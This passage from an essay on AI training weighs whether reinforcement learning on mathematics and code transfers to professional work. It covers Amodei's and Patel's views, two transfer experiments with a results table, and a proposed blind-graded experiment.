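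Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended a similar view in an interview with Patel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reports his reply that models already generalize widely beyond tasks with checkable answers. According to a summary by Summify, his main argument is an analogy with early language models. Those trained on a narrow range of text generalized poorly, and training on broader internet text fixed this. He expects a wider range of tasks to do the same for reinforcement learning.

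Patel doubts that this will be enough. He argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. Models learned to code quickly because developers can copy a software project as often as they like. It's also easy to check whether an online order went through, but models have been slower to learn to use websites, partly because a shop will block a thousand bots testing its checkout. Nobody can copy a lawsuit or an election, and models need far more practice than people do, so he thinks they will struggle to learn such work from the little experience available.

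He accepts that the strength of transfer is an open empirical question. He proposes that models learn on the job, with the user giving a thumbs up or down after a week of work together. That would provide real professional experience, but a single label would cover a whole week of decisions.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also mentions the companies that build training environments for skills such as writing financial models in Excel, and argues that a learner close to human ability wouldn't need these environments. This is suggestive, but a laboratory that believed in transfer might still train on Excel to get a better product this year.

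### Experiments on transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on a group of knowledge tests that included medical, legal and financial questions. The researchers then used GRPO to train three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems of one kind. The copy trained on mathematics and the copy trained on code both got worse at the knowledge questions.

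The copy that trained on knowledge questions got worse at them too, so the failure of indirect training is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. One model got 3.26% on a medical test with three possible answers, where guessing would get about a third right, so the test may partly have measured whether the software could read the model's answers.

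In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the kind of reward.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked by rule | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
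| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

On one conversation test, training on mathematics produced about 70% of the improvement that training on conversation did, and on a second test it produced 45%. More checkable tasks didn't close the gap. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Training on conversation also improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

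The starting models may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Yin and colleagues started with a model that had not been trained as an assistant, so any reinforcement learning might have taught it to finish its answers and stay on topic. Hu and colleagues mostly studied models that could already do this. Neither study tested long professional work. Conversation is closer to such work, but a model graded the conversations, and a pleasant, well-organized reply can still contain bad legal advice.

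### What would count as transfer

Improvements in commercial models can't settle the question, because laboratories train these models on a mixture of tasks. VADE's results don't settle it either, because its models trained on finance tasks and most of the outside tests were also in finance.

A better experiment would train one copy of a model on mathematics and code, a second on professional tasks, and a third only on using the tools and writing in the expected format. Professionals would then grade the copies' work on new assignments without knowing which copy produced it. If the copy trained on mathematics and code beat the one trained only on tools and format, its training would have transferred to professional work. The remaining gap between it and the copy trained on professional tasks would show what direct training adds. The graders should score calculation and judgment separately,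 because practice in mathematics might improve only calculation.

Some professional knowledge can't transfer from other tasks. A model can't learn from algebra that Bridgewater's investors find small stock market listings uninteresting, so someone has to tell it or show it examples. Training on other tasks might still reduce the number of examples it needs. A firm could measure this by counting how many expert labels each copy of the model needs to reach the 80% accuracy that Bridgewater's investors wanted.
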